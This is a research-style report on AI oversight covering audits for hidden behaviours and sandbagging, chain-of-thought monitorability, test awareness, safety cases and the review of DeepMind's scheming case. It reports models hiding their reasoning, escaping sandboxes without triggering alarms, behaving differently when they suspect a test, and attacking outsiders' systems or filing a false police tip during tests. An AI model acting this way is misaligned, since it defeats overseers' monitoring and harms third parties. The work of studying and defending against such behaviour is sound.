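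Auditors do better when a model doesn't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent examine five models together. The pair identified all three that had been trained to openly sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied a harder case, models that deliberately do badly on tests, but it had only one team of auditors and ten models, too few to estimate a detection rate. The paper also warns that a technique that looks promising once the answer is known may not have worked in a blind test.

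Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, address one reason audits fail, which is that a model may misbehave only in a situation the auditor would never think to try. They write a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and train the model on them, but let training change only a small share of the model's parameters, usually between 3 and 25 per cent. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn it faster than one that does not.

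The new method could tell the models apart in all five test pairs, in which one model misbehaved only when told that nobody would review its answers. Ten existing techniques could not. The method also worked on a publicly available model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. When training could change only 5 per cent of the adjustable numbers, this behaviour reached 64 per cent of its level after full training. Angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model, stayed at zero.

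With this method, the auditor still has to guess the behaviour, but not the situation. The guess can be approximate, since examples on a related topic were enough for seven of the AuditBench models. But auditors would not test for a behaviour that nobody suspects. Kane and colleagues also did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

All these success rates come from problems that somebody already knew about and, in most cases, had planted. They are weak evidence of how often auditors would find a behaviour unlike anything researchers have imagined. Planted problems are still useful for comparing methods, and a team that misses many of them should not be trusted to find stranger ones.

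### Whether the rules require a wider search

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, requires some search for unlisted risks. Signatories that develop the most advanced models must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a process to identify other large-scale risks from their models and do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

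California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, but a risk qualifies only if it is "foreseeable and material" and arises in one of several listed ways. A developer could comply without looking for a type of catastrophe that is not on the list. The law also requires reports of serious incidents, which may reveal an unlisted hazard, but only after something has gone wrong.

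Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary. The stronger safeguards in these frameworks mostly depend on named dangerous abilities, so a danger of any other kind would not trigger them. Some developers search more widely in practice. Anthropic, for example, carried out an open-ended audit before releasing Claude Opus 4.

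A duty to search for new risks is harder to enforce than a duty to run a particular test, because a developer that reports none may have searched thoroughly or hardly at all. Regulators could ask which methods the developer used, who took part and how many deliberately planted problems the search found. Anthropic has reported that one of its auditing agents found seven of ten planted behaviours, which is more informative than a statement that an audit found nothing unexpected.

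## Assumptions that held at first and later stopped holding

Even a good hazard search can go out of date, because it describes the world at the time of the search. American airlines used to train their crews to cooperate with hijackers because they assumed that hijackers wanted to land and bargain. Decades of experience supported this assumption until September 11, 2001, when hijackers set out to crash the planes into buildings.

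### How cooperation with hijackers stopped working

Before the 9/11 attacks, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, had approved a policy for hijackings called the Common Strategy. According to the 2004 report of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, crews were to go along with hijackers' demands, land the aircraft safely and leave the rest to the police or the military. The FAA's records showed that the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. Most hijackers wanted asylum or the release of prisoners, and they needed living hostages to get either.

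Other safeguards relied on the same assumption. Cockpit doors were easy to get through, and stronger ones would have made little difference while crews were instructed to cooperate. When stronger doors were discussed in early 2001, a pilots' union official said he would open even a vault door if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck. The military's procedures were based on the assumptions that a hijacked aircraft would be easy to identify, that there would be time to pass requests up the chain of command, and that nobody would use the aircraft as a missile. The military had nine minutes' notice of the first attack, the most it got for any of the four aircraft.

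Some people had thought of suicide hijackings. In 1994 hijackers seized an Air France airliner in Algiers, possibly to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. The FAA raised the danger with airlines and airports in early 2001 but discounted it because it had no sign that any group was considering such an attack.

On 11 September the passengers of United Airlines flight 93 had information that those on the earlier flights lacked. A warning about cockpit intrusions reached the pilots at 9:24, and the captain had just asked for confirmation when hijackers took over the aircraft at 9:28. Two other aircraft had already hit the World Trade Center. Passengers and crew telephoned people on the ground and learned what had happened in New York. Within half an hour of the hijacking, the passengers abandoned the long-standing policy of not resisting hijackers and began an assault on the cockpit at 9:57. The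 aircraft crashed in a Pennsylvania field at 10:03, about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington. Everyone on board died, but the hijackers did not reach their target.

Cooperation made sense as long as nearly all hijackers wanted to bargain. Suppose that 1 per cent of the people on board die if the crew cooperates with hijackers who want to bargain, and 20 per cent die if the crew fights them. If the hijackers mean to crash, everyone dies if the crew cooperates and half die if it fights. On average, cooperating saves more lives unless the chance that the hijackers mean to crash is above about 28 per cent. Counting people on the ground would lower that figure. A single suicide hijacking would not have justified telling every crew to fight, but the phone calls to United 93 raised the chance from almost nothing to near certainty.

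Overseers of AI systems seldom get such clear notice that an assumption has failed. The assumptions they rely on tend to weaken over months, from one model to the next, while everything may still seem to work.

### That models reason in readable text

Visible reasoning helps overseers only if it contains most of the thinking behind what a model does. In 2025 overseers had good grounds for relying on it. Baker and colleagues had found that monitors caught far more shortcuts when they could read a model's reasoning, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* supported the same conclusion for misbehaviour more generally. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended investing in this kind of monitoring alongside other methods, but warned that it might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affected it.

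Models also seemed unable to control their own reasoning. In early 2026 OpenAI and several universities gave 13 models problems to solve, with instructions about how their reasoning should look, such as avoiding certain words. The models followed the instructions between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. OpenAI called the low scores good news, since a model that cannot control its reasoning probably cannot disguise it.

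Later models followed such instructions much more often. On reasoning of moderate length, the rate was 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, in September, only about six months after the reassuring study.

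The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found the same trend in its own tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they expected, although the institute had forecast a decline in May. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures:

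| What AISI measured | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave a weak simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. The monitor in that experiment had access only to the model's actions, and the developer's safeguards were off. The 45 per cent figure covers only the runs in which the model tried to escape. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs.

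Independent researchers reached a similar figure for unwritten reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task that the model can complete half the time without writing anything down. The figure is probably 15 to 40 minutes, measured by how long a person would take. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

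Ordinary progress seems to cause much of the change. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models do more unwritten reasoning as their initial training achieves its purpose of making them better at predicting text. Some changes to models' internal design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes, although further training reduced that control in the early 2026 study. OpenAI cautions that the abilities to reason without writing and to control what is written are imperfect stand-ins for how well monitors work, but it expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Google could correct its accidental penalty on visible reasoning, but no developer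 will want to stop making models better at predicting text.

The assumption still partly holds. AISI's monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Recent models still struggled to keep specified content out of their reasoning when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. They were following instructions to leave it out, so the result does not show how often they would do so unprompted. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a pessimistic review of OpenAI's next models, Mowshowitz accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

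Developers may also be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Researchers deliberately degraded the reasoning of three test models, and the extra stage made that reasoning easier to monitor. The reward does not depend on any monitor's verdict, so it gives the model less reason to hide particular things from a monitor. Nobody yet knows whether the extra stage would offset the effect of better initial training in a leading model.

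### That behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Developers cannot test a model in every situation it will meet, so they test a sample and assume the model will behave much the same elsewhere. That assumption was reasonable while models did not distinguish tests from ordinary work.

By October 2025, safety testers could no longer assume that a model did not know it was being tested. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment suggesting that this awareness affected the model's behaviour. When researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more, so its ordinary test results had probably made it look better behaved than it was.

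Test designers have had trouble keeping up with more capable models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that these models are better at noticing invented data and obstacles that look planted, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning.

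One might expect models to behave better whenever they suspect a test. Two OpenAI researchers found the opposite in a study of six models, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared a test of whether coding agents heed warnings with similar situations in records of real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the results:

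| | In the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the model wrote that it was being tested | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |
| Rate of heeding warnings | Lower for all six models | Higher by 10.2–37.4 percentage points |

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the difference. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about heeding warnings, but only 22.8 per cent when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their work. In the second case, they presumably mistook the warning for one of those instructions.

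Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models, because correct guesses might have been more common on easy cases. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's actual purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate. These results are good evidence that the guess itself affects behaviour, although the study covered one kind of test and only roughly matched the test cases to real ones.

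A developer cannot correct for this by adding a fixed amount to every score. Judging by these six models, a score of 50 per cent in the test could mean anything from about 60 to 87 per cent in use, and the Claude experiment points to an error in the other direction. But the models that scored better in OpenAI's test still tended to do better in use, so the scores remained useful for ranking models even though they no longer gave a good estimate of how often each one would misbehave.

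*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI tried to make tests more realistic by having a new model continue real past conversations with identifying details removed. This works less well for agents that use tools, because another model has to invent the tools' replies, and inconsistencies in those replies can reveal that the setting is artificial.

Models can also mistake real work for a test. Between 5 and 23 per cent of the time, the six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study wrote that they were being tested when they were doing a real task. A model that makes this mistake may treat its actions as having no real consequences.

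### That test environments are sealed off

Developers measure a model's dangerous abilities by letting it use them. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests without the filters and monitoring that normally prevent misuse, because those would have hidden what the models could do. The models kept their safety training, and the tests ran on equipment with no access to the company's sensitive systems. Testing without the filters and monitoring was reasonable if the models could not reach anyone else's systems either.

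In several tests, models could reach the internet even though they had been told they were offline. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July 2026, found signs of the problem and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. It initially reported attacks on three organisations, the earliest in April.

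In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth attack, from January, described in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent*. Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally broken the machine it was supposed to attack, which made the task impossible. It tried eight times to abandon the task but had no way to do so, and then attacked a stranger's machine that it took to be part of the exercise. The possibility that the machine might belong to an outsider came up in only 1 per cent of the model's blocks of reasoning. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it never gave outside ownership as the likely answer.

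An open connection mattered less when models could do little with it. A weak model in a poorly isolated environment would probably have failed its exercise and harmed nobody, so the fault could have gone unnoticed. The same partner built the tests in which all four incidents happened, so one repeated mistake may explain them all.

Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, covered less serious behaviour on live websites, some of them run by government agencies. In one test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Several times, when the copy was unavailable, it submitted the real form.

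In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* notes that the model's instructions ruled out creating accounts but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text, not trying to deceive anyone.

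The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police say they heard about it in the week of 5 October. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the police had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the October cases minimal.

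The tip came five days before Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests. That halt did not cover ordinary web tasks, which relied on a similar assumption that nothing a model did in a test would affect outsiders. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal tests. When an assumption fails in one place, people need to check everywhere else that relies on it, which took more than two months in this case. OpenAI had the problem too, and paused its most advanced training in September after a research model gained limited internet access.

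The narrower assumption that the sandbox itself would contain models held up better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a search of recent tests of unreleased models found no cases in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox to reach outside systems. The search did find faulty settings that models had used, but none of these led to harm outside. The known attacks on outsiders happened where someone had left a connection open.

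### Keeping watch on an assumption

An organisation needs something to measure, a threshold for acting, a person responsible, and an agreed response if it is to notice in time that an assumption is failing. The table shows how a developer might arrange this for the three assumptions. The thresholds are only examples.

| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
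| Models reason in readable text | Hardest problems solved without written working | 5 minutes of a student's time | Head of monitoring | Limit what agents may do until monitors that do not need the reasoning have proved themselves |
| Tests predict use | Difference between matched cases in tests and in use | 10 percentage points | Head of testing | Stop quoting the score as a forecast, and rebuild the test |
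| Test environments are sealed | Connections from a test to the outside | One | Head of security | Stop every test with the same set-up, search old records and tell anyone affected |

Developers already do some of this. OpenAI has started tracking the difference between tests and use, and all six of the models studied would have exceeded the threshold in the table. Anthropic has built a detector for models that probe their test environment aggressively or unexpectedly gain internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, without waiting for a meeting. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) recommends that all leading developers publish how their models' skill at predicting text relates to their unwritten reasoning. Outsiders could then also monitor whether the first assumption still holds.

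The threshold has to leave room for the next model's improvement. In AISI's maths tests, a single new model raised the difficulty of problems that models could solve without written working from about 6 minutes to about 40, nearly sevenfold. If a developer believes that its monitors will become unreliable at 30 minutes, and the next model might bring a similar increase, the developer has to act at about four and a half minutes. The models before GPT-6 Astra had already passed that level, when a 30-minute threshold would have seemed comfortably distant.

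The owner needs the authority to carry out the response. Carlucci and colleagues found that published arrangements for AI agents often named nobody who could restrict a system's use. Sharing work with a partner makes this harder, because each side may believe the other has checked the connection. Naming one person at the developer who must see the result of a connection test before each run would remove that doubt with little effort.

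A response can also be small. If the FAA had kept a list of hijackings in which the attackers might have meant to crash the aircraft, it would have included the 1994 case. That case alone would not have raised the chance of a suicide attack close to 28 per cent, so crews would have been right to keep cooperating in general. But the FAA could have told them which signs meant the usual policy no longer applied, such as hijackers taking the controls themselves.

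The measures used to check an assumption can fail along with it. Researchers often measure whether a model recognises tests by counting how often it says so in its visible reasoning. If models write down less of their reasoning, the count will fall even if they recognise every test, and a developer could mistake this for an improvement. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra already recognised some tests without saying so. Comparing models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in use avoids this problem, because it does not require them to say that they recognise a test.

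## Safety cases that state their assumptions and invite challenge

An organisation can monitor an assumption only if someone there knows the organisation relies on it. Developers can make their assumptions explicit by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of the most advanced AI systems should also be able to explain why they think those systems are safe enough, and offers safety cases as one way to do so. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the debate about how well the method suits AI is still young.

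### From the top claim to the doubts

A safety case starts with a top claim, which should state the system, its use, the harm in question and how long the claim will hold. The author divides this claim into sub-claims, and divides those again until each is narrow enough to support with evidence such as test results. The author also has to explain why the sub-claims at each level together establish the claim above them, and why each piece of evidence supports its sub-claim.

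A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine one of these steps. The author can answer it with more evidence, narrow the claim or change the system. If the doubt remains, someone has to estimate the risk and decide whether to accept it.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, use the example of RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people. It wants an AI coding agent to write some of the robots' software. Suppose RobotCorp's top claim is that, over the next six months, the agent's code will not cause a robot to seriously injure anyone. If the company relies on three layers of protection, a much simplified case might look like this:

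| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The speed limiter works whatever the agent writes | The agent cannot edit the limiter's code | The limiter gets its speed readings from code that the agent can edit |
| Engineers catch dangerous code before release | They caught 19 of 20 faults that colleagues had planted | The agent's faults may be harder to spot than the planted ones |
| The company can withdraw bad code before it hurts anyone | A practice withdrawal took two hours | Robots in customers' factories may already be running the code |

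The agent cannot edit the speed limiter, as the evidence shows, but the limiter could still fail. RobotCorp could address this doubt by giving the limiter its own sensor, which would make the robot safer and improve the argument.

Planting more faults would test the second sub-claim better, because engineers who catch only 80 per cent of faults would still catch at least 19 out of 20 about 7 per cent of the time. The company also needs a reason to think the three layers won't fail together.

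Barrett and colleagues themselves raise the problem of code in shipped products. They also say that staff may take too long to respond after they detect a problem, and that the agent may become more capable while the claim is still in force.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire in flight over Helmand province in Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died, the largest loss of British service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War. An exposed hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel, as Haddon-Cave (2017) explains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

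The Nimrod's safety case was completed 18 months before the fire. The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote it, and another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers, in a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks from the hot pipe and from a modification for in-flight refuelling, and would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

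Haddon-Cave concluded that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the people preparing the safety case engaged in what the inquiry called archaeology, hunting for old design documents that would show the aircraft was safe instead of looking for gaps in its safety.

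The 30 years were also poor evidence. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the loss depended on design flaws that dated from 1969, 1979 and 1989. When work on the safety case began in 2001, the aircraft had been flying with all three flaws for only about 12 years. A fleet that would lose an aircraft to fire once every 20 years on average would still have a 55 per cent chance of getting through 12 years without a loss. Earlier incidents should also have served as warnings.

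A general objection to safety cases is that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and they will find plenty if the system usually works. The finished document then makes it look as if they had tested their original belief. The standard example is the Nimrod, where an independent adviser did not prevent this.

The Haddon-Cave inquiry blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism, and recommended a new approach to safety cases rather than an end to them. The government accepted this and most of the other recommendations. But more competent authors would only partly solve the problem, since competent people who set out to show that a system is safe also tend to find what they are looking for. A more direct solution is to give somebody else the job of showing that the system is unsafe.

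### A challenge to Google DeepMind's case

Six outside reviewers took on that job with a safety case that Google DeepMind had published in May 2025. It concerned scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind argued that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way when used inside the company:

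1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It would also need basic situational awareness, meaning some grasp of what it is and of the setting in which it operates.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. It therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The conclusion follows if the two premises are true, and DeepMind does not have to prove that the model has no bad aims, which would be harder. DeepMind supported the second premise with tests that stood in for real scheming, and the need for stealth with a comparison to employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would presumably have to be as skilled as those people to succeed.

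*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review that took roughly four person-months. The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not influence each other. Two of them then went through every step of the argument, each taking one branch and criticising the other's work. The team drew its own model of the system, worked out for itself how harm could occur, weighed the test evidence and wrote three arguments for the opposite conclusion. The initial doubts already included many of the eventual findings, and the more experienced reviewers had spotted more of them.

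They mainly challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, using two cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused enormous damage without hiding anything. One was the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. The other happened at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, on 1 August 2012. A faulty software release sent more than four million orders into the stock market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, the damage resulted from access to a powerful system and the failure of the usual checks.

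DeepMind had not set a threshold for severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital does not meet that definition, because it lost less than $500 million. CrowdStrike does, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

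It does less to undermine the claim that a scheming model would need stealth. Companies make vast numbers of software changes and very few end in disaster, so a model trying to cause one would have to find a harmful change that looked harmless to the people checking it. That takes some skill at concealment, though perhaps much less than the best humans have. The reviewers did not need to show that stealth is irrelevant, because DeepMind's tests were meant to rule out only the highest level of stealth.

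The reviewers also argued that a model's surroundings can make up for abilities it lacks. For example, staff may give it information about its situation, or more access than the task needs. The reviewers described the deployed system as having 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people in charge. DeepMind had tested only one, the language model itself.

One of the reviewers' scenarios, published in April 2026, was a test environment that somebody had mistakenly left connected to the internet with powerful credentials. Three months later, Anthropic began to find real attacks that its models had made from test environments left online by mistake. In one attack, the model mistook a stranger's machine for part of its exercise, so it had no reason to hide. None of the attacks caused severe harm by the reviewers' definition, but they show that a model can harm outsiders without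 stealth.

#### How much the tests proved

The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on tasks of this kind, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. They reached this judgment by asking how much more likely the results would be if the model lacked an ability than if it had it.

Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of having a dangerous ability, and a model without the ability would fail the tests 95 per cent of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5 per cent of the time, a failure lowers the chance that the model has it to 5 per cent. But a model with the ability might fail 60 per cent of the time, because it deliberately underperformed or because the tasks were unlike real work. In that case, a failure lowers the chance only to 39 per cent. DeepMind had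 not shown that its model was performing as well as it could, so the reviewers could not treat a failure as strong evidence that the model lacked the ability. The reviewers did not publish their own numbers because people would disagree too much about which inputs to use.

The case was also meant to cover the model's immediate successors for up to four months. The reviewers pointed out that DeepMind would spend those months making its models better at planning and at understanding their situation, because customers want both. They thought the case should state what a model would have to do before the argument no longer held.

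#### What the reviewers could not see

The review covers only what DeepMind had made public. The published case referred to threat modelling that it did not include. It did not specify which staff could use the model or how the company would oversee them. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees. The reviewers saw no hazard log and no estimate of the remaining risk. DeepMind may have had such documents, so their absence from the paper is weak evidence of how carefully the company worked.

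The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model or had written it as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which would be harsh if it was only research. They praised the case as unusually explicit for a public justification and said its shortcomings reflected the state of the field.

DeepMind played a small part in the review. It clarified the intended top claim before the work began and could comment on a draft near the end. Its original paper had already raised several of the reviewers' doubts. For example, DeepMind acknowledged that an AI system might act too fast for human overseers, and that large volumes of AI-written code might be checked less thoroughly than human work. It still expected the argument to hold for the near future. The reviewers objected that it had neither estimated these risks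 nor explained why they were acceptable.

### Whether the people deciding understand the case

A sound safety case protects nobody if the person who approves it does not understand it. In the past, a company could hardly produce a good safety case unless someone there understood the system. Barrett and colleagues, who include two people from the DeepMind review, argue that this is no longer true, because companies are under pressure to decide quickly and AI can now write documents that look coherent even if no person understands them.

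Their remedy, published in August 2026, has two parts. The first is a document explaining why the organisation's understanding is good enough. The people writing it check that the argument is coherent, that it is based on facts, and that it agrees with what outsiders know or that they can explain why it doesn't. They also list their simplifications and ask whether each is close enough to the truth for this decision. For RobotCorp, one such simplification would be treating the agent as unchanged for six months.

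The second part is a personal statement by the decision-maker, who must show that they can explain, reason with, challenge and revise the safety case, and predict what would happen in new circumstances. They must also write down what they do not understand and whether it matters. A RobotCorp director who could not predict the effect of a failed speed sensor would not be ready to sign.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on RobotCorp and on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superintelligent AI. They report that using the method changed the safety argument, the system's design and the decision. But they played the roles themselves, and they did not give their tests of a decision-maker's understanding to any real decision-maker. Nobody knows, therefore, whether the tests would separate people who understand a case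 from people who have memorised a summary.

Stating a safety case's assumptions and inviting challenge addresses what went wrong with the Nimrod. Human Factors 101 notes that the Ministry of Defence was accused of having "outsourced its thinking" along with the safety case. An official who had to explain why the hot pipe could not ignite leaking fuel might have found that nobody had an explanation.

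### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI began to adopt safety cases in autumn 2026. In July, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

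The September guidelines include some protection against authors who only confirm what they believe. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. Those in charge of the run should be accountable for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the document seriously, but not to doubt assumptions that all the managers share, and the managers presumably also want the run to go ahead.

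By November OpenAI was using safety cases, but it had not published a complete one that outsiders could examine as the six reviewers did DeepMind's. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must also be linked to an approved safety case. This makes it hard to start such a job without a safety case, though the quality of the cases depends on the people who approve them.

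OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards from within the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's hope that they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. If they work full time, that is 24 person-months, about six times the effort of the DeepMind review. They will also see training data and internal records that the DeepMind reviewers did not have.

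The arrangement has limits. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but points out that OpenAI's chief executive had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, which the arrangement does not give them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for working covertly against their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not happened in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. All four concern one threat that researchers have discussed for years. The assessors may notice other problems, but the plan does not depend on their doing so.

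### Threats that nobody has named

A second group of reviewers can add only the threats that they can think of. The reviewers listed about a dozen defeaters for DeepMind's top claim and the premise about what severe harm requires, and DeepMind had already raised five of them. The rest came from people who had different experience and whose job was to challenge the safety case rather than make it, but every item on the list was still something specialists could imagine.

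A defeater can help against threats nobody has named by showing that the safety argument never covered them. The CrowdStrike outage, for example, shows that severe harm can happen without exceptional stealth, though it does not predict what Gemini might do. Tests for exceptional stealth therefore cannot rule out routes to harm that do not need it, including those nobody has described. Finding one counterexample to a sweeping premise is also far easier than listing every danger the premise was supposed to exclude.

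A developer can then replace the premise with one that depends less on predicting how harm will happen. For example, RobotCorp could swap the claim that its engineers have thought of every way the agent might write dangerous code, which is almost certainly false, for the claim that the robot's motor is too weak to injure anyone. The new claim covers faults nobody has imagined, but it holds only if any harm would come from the motor's force. It would not cover the robot dropping a heavy box on someone.

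An author can also record a general doubt, such as "there may be routes to harm that are not on this list". Nobody can disprove this doubt, and it applies to every system, so on its own it gives no reason to approve one system and reject another. It is more useful if the company ties it to an action. For example, the company could use the agent on one product first, or agree in advance to suspend approval after any incident of a kind missing from the case until someone has revised the case.

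Even a specific doubt may achieve nothing if nobody is required to act on it. TEPCO's calculation of a 15-metre tsunami was in effect a defeater for Fukushima Daiichi's flood protection, but the company added no protection while it waited for a review. A safety case that included the calculation would have made the problem visible, but someone would still have needed the authority to act on it and a deadline for doing so.

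Reviewers could also estimate how many doubts they have missed. Suppose six people read a case separately and list their doubts. The lists contain 60 entries, including 15 doubts that appear on only one list. The Good–Turing method then suggests that about a quarter (15/60) of a seventh reader's entries would be new. A reader who listed ten doubts would add two or three, so it would be too early to stop. If only one doubt were unique to one list, another similar reader would probably add little.

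The DeepMind reviewers wrote their first lists separately, so those lists could have been used for such an estimate. Comparing their final list with DeepMind's would not work, because they had read DeepMind's doubts before writing their own. A low estimate from six software engineers would mean only that a seventh would find little. People with different backgrounds, such as a nurse or a burglar, might still find a great deal.

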